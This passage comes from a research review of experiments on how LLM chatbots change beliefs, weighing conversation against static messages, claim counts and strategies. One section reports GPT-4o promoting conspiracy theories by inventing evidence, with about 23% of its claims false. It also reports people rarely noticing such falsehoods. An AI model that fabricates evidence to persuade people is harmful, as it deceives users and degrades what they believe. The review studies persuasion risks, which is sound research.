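For old conspiracy theories, a model can draw on decades of published rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a model could reduce belief in theories too new to have such rebuttals. The first experiment ran 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The second ran about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when somewhat more was known. The analyses covered 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, with conspiratorial beliefs about the event. They talked either to a Gemini model that argued against those beliefs or to one that debated cats and dogs. A further group read a fact sheet.

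The conversations reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the cats-and-dogs conversations. The fact sheet, which was the same for everyone, was less effective than the chatbot in both experiments.

The effect, about 7 points, was roughly half of what the 2024 study found, even though these conversations had at least five rounds instead of three. The extra opportunities to use replies did not make up for the shortage of evidence. The effect may also have been smaller because the researchers used other models, included people whose answers were only possibly conspiratorial, and counted anyone who quit partway as unchanged.

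The model also argued differently when less was known about the event. Compared with conversations about older theories, a smaller share of its sentences about the Trump shooting used facts and logic. A larger share stressed how much was still unknown, recommended credible sources, or asked the person questions such as what evidence would change their mind. But learning a person's reasons helps little if nobody can answer them well yet.

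Costello, Rabb and colleagues also looked for effects on later beliefs, with mixed results. Two months after the first experiment, police charged another man with trying to assassinate Trump. Among people who had argued with the chatbot about the earlier attempt, the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about this one were about half those of the other participants. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on what people believed a month later about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The people who had those conversations believed in other popular conspiracy theories 3.3 points less than the control groups did, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey. These follow-ups did not measure whether belief in the original theory stayed down, so the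 two-month result from 2024 remains the best evidence that the effect lasts.

### Chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories

If chatbots persuade mainly through facts, promoting a false theory should be harder than refuting one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

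The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily, with similar results: a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. Although the average shifts in the first experiment were similar in both directions, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

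The model had increased belief in the theories partly by making false claims. An automated fact-check found that about 23% of the ordinary GPT-4o's claims were clearly false when it argued for a theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. In the third experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were false dropped to 6%, and the rise in belief dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against the theories remained almost as persuasive, reducing belief by 11.0 points.

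Under the instruction, the model could still read everything people wrote, but it lost more than half of its effect when it could no longer invent evidence. So access to replies is not enough without something persuasive to say. Replies may still have contributed to the effect, since a model that is free to invent evidence can produce a "fact" to fit any objection. In that case, fabrication and adaptation would strengthen each other. The instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully in general.

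Corrections easily reversed these gains. One participant initially gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft. The rating rose to 99 after a conversation in which GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, then fell to 10 after a second conversation that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Because everyone who had heard arguments for a theory received a correction straight away, the experiments didn't test whether the false beliefs would have lasted as long as the corrected ones did in 2024.

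## Conversation compared directly with a static message

Most of the conspiracy experiments had no group that read a static message. Other experiments, on subjects from immigration to recycling, randomly assigned people to talk to a persuader or receive a static message arguing for the same position. The largest study found a clear advantage for conversation, but most of the others did not.

### The UK study

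In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The models argued for a politically balanced set of 707 issue stances, and each model's instructions included one of eight persuasion strategies, picked at random. Participants had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. They earned nothing extra by continuing, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

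In two of the experiments, another group read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points compared with the control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points further. GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.60. The published paper gives the gains from conversation as 41% and 52%, although the first percentage doesn't quite fit the other figures, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. With both models, the message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of the conversation.

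Hackenburg and colleagues included the static messages to check an assumption behind their main research, that talking to an AI persuades people more than reading a message from it. They did not set out to explain the gap, so they had no group that read a longer text. Even seven 100-word replies from the AI would total 700 words, three and a half times the length of the static message. Elsewhere in the study, Hackenburg and colleagues link each extra fact-checkable claim to about 0.3 points of persuasion. If that link is causal, ten extra claims would account for the whole advantage of conversation with GPT-4o, even if the model made no use of the person's replies.

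Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study shows how much the volume of text could matter when the number of turns stays the same. In one condition, they made the AI write like a human debater, with about 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds before each one. Its conversations had about as many turns as those of the unrestricted AI (6.4 against 6.5), but it persuaded people 4.2 points less. That difference is bigger than the advantage of conversation in the 2025 study. Some of it may come from the delay, since waiting a minute and a half for each short message is tedious.

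The restricted AI's results are also some evidence that persuasion depends on more than the amount of text. The AI wrote only about 330 words per conversation and still matched the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points. The 200-word messages from 2025 moved people by 6 or 7 points. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 study used newer models and the debaters had chosen issues they expected to argue well.

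### Experiments that found no clear advantage

Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on political and social topics in schools. Except for people who started out neutral, GPT-4 always argued against the respondent's own position. It did so in one of four ways:

- **Generic message.** GPT-4 wrote one persuasive message without any information about the respondent.
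- **Microtargeted message.** GPT-4 wrote one message using the respondent's answers to the demographic questions in the survey.
- **Direct persuasion.** GPT-4 gave arguments and responded to replies over six turns.
- **Motivational interview.** GPT-4 spent six turns asking questions that might lead people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. Its instructions ruled out new arguments.

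One control group read a message about board games, and the other had a conversation about them. The first three approaches had similar effects, although Argyle and colleagues had expected the four to rank in the order above, from weakest to strongest. Across both experiments, effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect on attitudes.

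Comparing direct persuasion with the microtargeted message is the fairest test of conversation here, because GPT-4 had the respondent's background in both. The main arguments were also similar, judging by GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries of each text's core argument, which largely overlapped across groups. The motivational interview depended most on replies, since GPT-4 could add no arguments of its own. Its poor result is consistent with the No Facts arm's in the conspiracy research, where a model that could read every reply but offer no evidence also persuaded people much less.

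Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could have detected differences larger than about 1.5 points. All their effects were small, so if conversation had added 41% to 52%, as in the UK study, the gain would have been only 1.0 to 2.1 points. The experiments could easily have missed a gain in the lower part of that range, so they don't clearly contradict the UK study. However, the single messages sometimes did better than the conversations, so there is no sign of even a small advantage for conversation. The conversations may also have been too brief to show one. The treatments took a few minutes at most, and everyone had to complete exactly six turns, whether or not they had more to say.

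In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) tried to make the conversations more natural. Their main experiment, entirely in Hebrew, split 200 participants into four groups of 50. Everyone answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either discussed all five questions with a partner on the messaging app Telegram or read one paragraph by a partner about each question. The partner was a person or a GPT-4 bot, and participants knew which.

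People changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs, or 48 and 46 of the 250 answers in each group. With human partners, the figures were 23.6% for discussion and 21.2% for reading. Havin and Kleinman's statistical tests favoured the conclusion that the format made no difference.

However, the similar totals could hide a real difference between the formats. With so few answers, the margin of error on the bot comparison is at least 7 percentage points either way. A relative gain of 41%, as in the UK study, would be about 7.5 percentage points, which the data don't quite rule out. Yes-or-no answers also miss shifts in opinion too small to change the answer. And no group answered the questions twice without hearing from a partner, so some of the changes may be ordinary wavering. Even people who already agreed with the bot sometimes switched after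 reading its paragraphs, which doesn't look like persuasion.

Sample size was less of a problem in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which compared chatbots with videos. A video is also a static message, since it can't respond to the viewer. The first experiment, with 5,198 people, tested arguments for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who couldn't afford college. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.363 and the video by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196.

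The second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements did slightly better, by 0.059 on the five-point scale, or about 1.5 points on a 0–100 scale. When the researchers counted only whether people supported the policy, the two were practically equal.

These videos were a tough comparison for the chatbot. Chen and colleagues chose the teacher's video because it had worked well in earlier research, and it had a face, a voice and a true story. It probably also contained more words, since the chatbot wrote a median of 258 and someone speaking for three minutes says about 400. So the experiments show that a short chat is not reliably more persuasive than a good static message. The chatbot may still have benefited from people's replies, but if so, the benefit was only enough to make up for its other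 disadvantages.

### Longer texts and shared arguments

A fairer static message would be as long as the conversation and take as much time. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, a trial with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK. The parents had a child who had not received the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of several cancers, or weren't sure whether their child had. One group had to spend at least three minutes reading their own government's material about the vaccine, which was 589 to 680 words long. Two other groups spent at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating before the chat began. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style and averaged 821 words per conversation.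 The other was limited to three sentences per message and averaged 373 words, over more frequent exchanges.

Compared with reading nothing, reading the government material raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations. The usual chatbot raised it by 0.48, and the brief one, which had more back-and-forth and less text, by 0.33. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the three reliably. Still, the advantage of conversation did not appear when the static text was longer and the minimum time was the same, even though the chatbots also personalized their messages. After 45 days, only the parents who had read the government material still had higher intentions than the control group.

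In the second survey, 39 parents assigned to the usual chatbot and 33 assigned to the brief one started but never gave a final rating, compared with 9 in the reading group. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing ratings statistically. If the parents who dropped out were the hardest to persuade, the chatbots' results may be too favourable. Some of the reading material's effect may also come from the authority of a public health agency.

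Costello and colleagues had the model tailor the single message in *Just the Facts* to each person, so personalization can't explain the difference between the 364 people who read it and the 336 who had a conversation. The message produced 79% of the conversation's effect, which leaves about 2.7 points for everything that the later rounds added. This is close to the 2.94 and 3.60 points in the UK study. But the later rounds added more text as well as responses to what the person had said, so feedback contributed at most about 2.7 points, unless the extra text put people off.

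Two experiments used the same arguments in both formats. In the earlier one, Altay and colleagues tried to change attitudes to genetically modified food. A short message about the scientific consensus on its safety made people's attitudes more positive than a control message did. Rebuttals of the most common objections worked much better, but they found no evidence that choosing rebuttals through a chatbot was more persuasive than seeing the whole list. The people who were initially most opposed changed their attitudes most.

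That chatbot predated modern LLMs and sent prewritten text, so the result shows that letting people find the relevant rebuttal adds little when they could read all the rebuttals anyway. The formal account predicts this when the message is complete and loses little by being long. An LLM can also write a new answer to an unanticipated objection, which the experiment didn't test.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did use an LLM. The researchers wrote five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with a supporting fact. Participants read an essay, talked to a chatbot or played a text-based adventure game, all built from the same five points. After each chatbot message, a program checked which facts had come up, and participants could end the session only when all five had. The chatbot could respond to people and reorder its points,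 but it couldn't drop any.

Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group. The groups did not differ significantly in whether people believed more strongly that recycling or public transport was effective, or intended to do more about it. The chatbot group remembered more facts the next day (2.93 out of 5, against 2.07), but that difference could also be due to chance.

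The study had only 43 participants, with 14 in the chatbot group and 14 in the essay group, so those percentages represent 11 and 4 people. Participants judged for themselves whether they had changed, which is less reliable than comparing ratings from before and after. Most of them already recycled or used public transport, so they had little room to change. The chatbot and the essay gave the same facts, but chatbot sessions lasted nearly ten minutes on average, while the essay group could leave after a short minimum reading time, so the increase in importance could come from spending longer on the subject.

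### The 2025 meta-analysis

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Its main question was whether LLMs persuade people better than humans do, and it found no difference on average. Format made no significant difference when tested alone. In a statistical model that also accounted for the type of LLM and the topic, LLMs did better relative to humans in interactive studies than in studies of single messages, by about 0.49 standard deviations.

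That figure measures how the gap between LLMs and humans changes with the format, not how much conversation helps. If conversation helped both kinds of persuader equally, the figure would be zero, however large the benefit was. None of the 12 estimates compares a conversation with a static message from the same persuader.

The estimate is also fragile. In the list of included studies, every estimate for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 comes from single messages, and every estimate for Claude comes from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, with two estimates from political debates and two from stories about health. The model therefore has very little data to separate the effect of format from the effects of subject and LLM. Two of the "interactive" estimates come from the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the human side was a video. Hölbling and colleagues warn that a model with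 so many factors and so few studies may be fitting noise.

### Why the results differ

In their survey, Noels and colleagues describe the results of direct comparisons as mixed and suggest that they depend on how researchers design the interaction and what they measure. The table shows how much the static messages also differ.

| Study | Static message | Conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 200 words | About 7 turns, 9 minutes | Conversation ahead by 2.9 and 3.6 points |
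| Costello and colleagues | One tailored message | 3 rounds | Conversation ahead by about 2.7 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | One generic or tailored message | 6 turns | No clear difference |
| Havin and Kleinman | One paragraph per question | Open-ended chat about five questions | No clear difference |
| Chen and colleagues | Video of 3 minutes, or of 30–60 seconds | 258 or 281 words from the chatbot | Equal, or video slightly ahead |
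| Sehgal and colleagues | 589–680 words, at least 3 minutes | 821 or 373 words, at least 3 minutes | No advantage for conversation |
| Altay and colleagues | Full list of rebuttals | The same rebuttals, chosen in a chatbot | No clear difference |
| Alavi and colleagues | Essay with five facts | The same five facts, about 10 minutes | Chatbot ahead on importance only |

Conversation showed its clearest advantages when it was compared with a much shorter static message. The advantage disappeared when the static message was long or complete, as with the government material and the list of rebuttals. This pattern would be expected if most of the gain came from the amount of material. But the formal account also predicts it for a persuader that adapts well, because adapting helps most when the alternative is a single guess at the person's objection. The pattern alone can't show which explanation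 is right.

Differences between models don't explain much of the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues used an older model than the UK study did, and it may have been worse at using replies. But GPT-5.2 is far more capable than the UK study's GPT-4o, and it gained no more from conversation in *Just the Facts* than GPT-4o did in the UK.

The chatbot's instructions may matter more. Chen and colleagues based theirs on training materials for canvassers, which emphasize listening and building rapport. In the UK study, a similar strategy persuaded people less than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. A chatbot told to listen and build rapport may use its few hundred words to express sympathy instead of answering an objection.

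The studies also differed in their topics and questions. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about immigration many times, so neither format could offer them much new. Argyle and colleagues also averaged answers to three broad questions, about border spending, the number of immigrants and visas for workers, so a conversation that settled someone's worry about visas might hardly have moved the average. In the UK study, people rated a specific opinion and the model argued for a specific stance, so a good answer to one objection was more likely to affect the measured result.

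An outcome can also be too hard for either format to change. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Doudkin and colleagues on sustainable habits, in which neither static text nor a personalized chatbot significantly changed what people said they did. This result isn't evidence that the two formats are equally persuasive.

### Designs that would isolate feedback

To measure feedback, researchers would need at least two groups between the short text and the live conversation. One would read a long text that matches the conversation in length and claims. The other would have a conversation with a blind persuader, a model that can't see the replies. The total advantage of conversation then splits into three parts:

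$$E_{\text{live}} - E_{\text{short}} = (E_{\text{live}} - E_{\text{blind}}) + (E_{\text{blind}} - E_{\text{long}}) + (E_{\text{long}} - E_{\text{short}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of letting the persuader read the replies. The middle one is the effect of taking turns, typing answers and spending more time, with a persuader that learns nothing from the answers. The last is the effect of more text and more facts. The UK study measured only the total on the left.

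For the long text, researchers could extract the claims from a finished conversation and have a model rewrite them as an essay of the same length for another reader. An essay written from scratch would not be enough, because the live chatbot might make more claims or choose different ones. Readers would also have to spend a minimum time on the essay, as in the vaccine trial.

A blind persuader is easy to build, because the software only has to delete everything the person has written from the context window before each message and leave the model's own earlier messages. If Maya typed that she drives her father to dialysis, the chatbot would still carry on with its next point about the road charge. It also would never bring up details from a stranger's conversation, as a yoked control might.

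But Maya would soon notice that the blind chatbot was ignoring her. She might lose interest or become annoyed, which would make the live chatbot look better for reasons unrelated to how it chooses arguments. A second model could reduce this problem by reading her reply and adding one sympathetic sentence to the start of the next message, without passing anything to the model that argues. Comparing this version with the live chatbot would give a better estimate of how much adapting the argument helps, while comparing it with the fully blind version would show how much seeming to listen helps.

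A yoked control, by contrast, uses messages that match the live chatbot's exactly in length, style and claims. Researchers could make these messages less odd for a new reader by pairing people who gave similar reasons at the start and removing sentences about the first person's life. But careful pairing also makes the messages more relevant to the second reader. If that reader, like Maya, drives a parent to hospital, the yoked conversation contains much of what the chatbot learned from Maya, and the comparison will underestimate the value of her replies.

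None of the direct comparisons above used a yoked control or a blind persuader. Altay and colleagues and Alavi and colleagues came closest to matching the content of the conversation and the static message, and Sehgal and colleagues came closest to matching their length and time. The closest to a blind persuader is the random version of Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg's system, which answered the objections people picked but did not use those choices to infer their other beliefs.

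Such experiments would need many participants, because the effect of feedback is probably smaller than the total advantage of about 3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings after adjusting for where people started. If $\sigma$ is 20 points, an illustrative figure, a 3-point difference requires about 700 people per group and a 1-point difference about 6,300. Of the studies above, only the UK one was clearly large enough to look for a difference of 1 point.

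## Which features of the conversation change minds

In other experiments, everyone talked to an AI persuader, and researchers varied one feature of the conversation, such as what the model knew about the person, which strategy it followed or how much it could write. In most of these experiments the model could read every reply, so they show what affects persuasion besides access to replies. In one experiment, researchers also told the model to ignore the replies.

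### Knowing about the person in advance

Before each conversation in the 2025 UK study, people rated their attitude and explained it in a text box. Hackenburg and colleagues then randomly chose whether to give the persuader this information. In the first experiment, they added it to the model's instructions. In later experiments, they also used it in training, along with nine other details such as age, ideology and party. Averaged over these methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

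Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalization can help only if people respond differently to the same message, and they read the small gain as a sign that these differences are small. If they are right, adapting to replies can't add much either. In the formal account, a persuader gains nothing from learning someone's reason when nearly everyone has the same one.

However, the model without personal information also held a conversation. Even if the chatbot never received Maya's explanation, she could mention the dialysis trips in her first message. The experiment therefore measured the value of knowing her reasons from the start rather than a little later. Suppose this head start improved only one message in seven, and every message counted equally. A gain of 0.43 points would then mean that the same knowledge is worth about 3 points over a whole conversation, as much as the entire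 advantage of conversation over a static message in that study. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a small effect of personalization doesn't rule out a useful effect of replies.

A static message gives a cleaner test because its author can't learn from the reader's replies. Argyle and colleagues' microtargeted message did about as well as their generic one, which supports the view that differences between people matter little. But GPT-4 wrote the microtargeted message from demographic answers, and Maya's age and income would not have revealed that her father was on dialysis.

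### Eight ways to argue

Of the eight prompts that Hackenburg and colleagues assigned at random, the basic one only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The other seven added a strategy:

- **Information:** present many facts and pieces of evidence.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views and listen to them before arguing.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
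- **Norms:** show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the person's own moral values.
- **Debate:** use a mix of techniques found in UK parliamentary debates.
- **Mega:** read descriptions of all the strategies above, then use any of them or none.

The information prompt worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, 2.29 more than the basic prompt on average across the experiments. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points, while deep canvassing and moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

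The deep canvassing result matters most for the question of feedback. A persuader that listens first should learn more about the person than one that starts by arguing, and in the formal account asking a question added up to 2.7 points. But asking also uses up turns, and the average conversation had only seven, so a model that uses three to draw out someone's views has four left for arguments. The prompt's poor result suggests that losing turns for argument hurt persuasion more than knowing more about the person helped. The answers may still have been useful, but the model may have been bad at using them. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that strategies like this one may work less well for an AI than for a human, for instance if people think an AI has less empathy.

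Some evidence suggests that listening adds little to human persuasion too. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In their own study, the human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on information.

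The mega prompt, which let the model choose its strategy, is the closest the UK study came to testing adaptive strategy. A model with this prompt could tell someone a story, notice that they were unmoved and switch to evidence. It could also have matched the best prompt by using the information strategy with everyone. But the mega prompt can't have beaten the basic prompt by more than 1.37 points, the runner-up's margin, so it was at least 0.9 points less persuasive than the prompt that told the model to use information.

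One possible reason is that models can't tell from people's replies which strategy is working. Another is that models have mistaken ideas about what persuades people, and so choose storytelling or moral appeals too often. Results from the mega prompt can't distinguish these explanations, because the prompt didn't require the model to base its choice on the replies. The model could have settled on a strategy before the person had written anything of substance. A better test would compare the mega prompt with one that assigns a random strategy for the whole conversation, and check whether the model switched strategies after signs that the current one was failing.

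### Counting the claims

Prompts that led to more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density by having GPT-4o pick out every such claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts agreed well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87).

The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77 (0.76 in the Hackenburg and colleagues preprint), but the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The interval is wide because the analysis compares prompts, not individual conversations, and there were only eight prompts in each of four sets of conversations. The researchers compared prompts because they had assigned them at random. Comparing individual conversations would be less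 reliable, since a person who is already interested may both draw out more facts and be easier to persuade.

The slope is much more certain, at 0.30 points of persuasion per claim, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38. So persuasion seems to rise with the number of claims, but it is unclear how closely individual prompts follow that trend. In a separate analysis of all the experimental conditions, which also differed in model and training, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

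Because the prompts were randomly assigned, they probably caused the differences in persuasion, but the number of claims may not be the reason. A model told to present evidence probably also spends fewer words on sympathy and sounds more knowledgeable. It may be less accurate too. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

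The false claims don't seem to explain the gain. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test, though, because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to be accurate removed far more falsehoods, and GPT-4o became less than half as effective at promoting the theories. Invented evidence may matter more when there is little true evidence to use.

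People are also poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. If people don't notice that a claim is false, they can't object to it on those grounds, so a persuader that learned from replies would get little feedback against making such claims.

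### AI against expert humans

The 2026 study tested the role of information by comparing AI with people who argue professionally or competitively. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In the three experiments on political attitudes, persuadees discussed one of ten UK policy proposals with a human or an AI, without being told which. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and all used the information strategy that had worked best in 2025.

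Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the humans a good chance. They ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders in most of the groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
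|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment, while the others pool all three. Measured within a single experiment, the lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.)

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters feedback that no persuader gets during a conversation. They could review their own transcripts, see how far each person's rating had moved, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours of coaching, they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but their gain of 1.0 point was not statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5). One reason may be that each debater had only about 20 past conversations to learn from. Ratings are so noisy that it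 is hard to tell from 20 of them which arguments worked.

The AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among people who knew more (5.4 points), which would fit with it persuading people by telling them things they didn't know. Its wording doesn't seem to explain the lead. Earlier research by Schoenegger and colleagues had linked an AI's persuasiveness to language that expresses conviction, but in this study the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

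### What the speed limit removed

Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to a debater's pace, with about 50 words and a 92-second wait per message. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

The constrained AI lost 4.2 points because of the limit on how much text it could produce and how fast. Lost access to feedback can't explain the drop, because the AI could still read and answer every reply.

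Judging by people's ratings of their partner, the main loss was information. Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7 points.

Still, limiting throughput also limits how much of a person's reply the AI can address. If Maya writes that exemptions mean forms, that the buses don't run near the hospital and that she doesn't trust the council, a model with 300 words can answer all three objections, but one with 50 words has to pick one. Some of the 4.2 points may therefore reflect answers that the model could have given with more room. People also felt less understood, which fits this explanation, although the long wait could also have caused that.

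The constrained AI's remaining effect of nearly 10 points is harder to divide up, because it combines whatever the AI gained from reading the replies with the effect of its dozen claims, which might have worked just as well in a fixed order. Limiting the AI's speed shows how much less persuasive it becomes when it can still read replies, but doesn't show how much reading them contributes.

The loss was also smaller than the claim counts would suggest. The constrained AI made 25 fewer claims, which at 0.30 points each would mean a loss of 7.5 points, but it lost only 4.2. The first dozen claims apparently persuade more than the next two dozen. That could be because people stop taking in new facts, or because a model with little space keeps its best points. The constrained AI also made more claims per word, about one every 30 words compared with one every 50 for the unconstrained version. Costello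 and colleagues' Concise arm fits the same pattern, since it made a third fewer claims with no detectable loss of persuasion.

### Voters and a model without facts

An experiment can also restrict what the model says without limiting how much it says. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants had three rounds of conversation with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they knew the AI would try to persuade them.

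*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* began with a US election experiment, where the evidence on strategies came from observing which ones the model happened to use. In the journal's review file, a referee objected that this evidence was only correlational and asked for strategies to be assigned at random. The Canadian and Polish experiments include this random assignment.

People rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the gap between those who had talked to AIs arguing for opposing candidates. This gap is about twice as large as the effect of one AI, because the two pull in opposite directions. With the usual instructions, it was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. When the instructions barred the model from using facts, the gap shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. One of the Polish models without facts argued for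 Karol Nawrocki but moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his rival.

These models still had information about which candidate the person preferred and which issue they cared about most, and they had access to every reply. Without evidence to offer, this information was evidently not enough, as was also the case in the No Facts arm of the conspiracy research.

But the two arms differed in more than their use of facts. The usual instructions told the model to address concerns and counter arguments thoughtfully. The no-facts version left that out and banned counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any strategy based on reasons. If a voter objected that a candidate's housing plan was too expensive, the model could answer with a metaphor but not a rebuttal. The instructions therefore removed most of the ways the model could use an objection, so some of the lost points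 may be due to the model making less use of the voter's replies.

### A model told not to adapt

Another arm of the Polish experiment bears more directly on feedback. Lin and colleagues told the model not to tailor its messages to the person's concerns, questions or background, and not to adjust its tone or content to their reactions. They told it to acknowledge each reply briefly, then return to reasons that would appeal to a general audience. They also withheld the usual information about the person's preferences. This is close to testing a persuader that can't see replies, but the model could still see them, and they may still have influenced its messages.

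The gap between the opposing AIs was 1.6 points smaller than with the usual instructions, but the interval ran from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger. The best guess is therefore that advance information and adaptation together produced about a sixth of the effect, or 0.8 points for each AI, though the data are compatible with anything from none of it to more than half. Barring facts in another arm of the same experiment narrowed the gap by 7.7 points, a clearly detectable change.

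Even the 1.6-point estimate isn't the effect of feedback alone, because this arm also lacked the personal profile and the instructions to use analogies and metaphors. The profile may not have mattered much, since personalization added little in the UK study, but nobody tested it separately here.

The results for turnout are more confusing. With the usual instructions, talking to an AI that favoured Rafał Trzaskowski made his supporters 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote than talking to an AI that favoured Nawrocki. This advantage disappeared when the model could not adapt, but it also disappeared in another arm that kept the personal profile and dropped most of the advice on how to persuade. Both drops were statistically significant. The second arm did not ban adapting, so something else must have caused its drop, and it is unclear whether the ban caused the drop in the first.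 Among Nawrocki's supporters, the estimate for the arm without adaptation was in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant.

### People argue less with an AI

The amount of feedback also depends partly on the persuadee. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes a series of studies with Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

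In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its code. They therefore saw little point in trying to change its mind, and Tomaino attributes AI's extra persuasiveness to this lack of resistance. Putting an objection into words probably strengthens it, so people who don't voice their objections may be easier to persuade.

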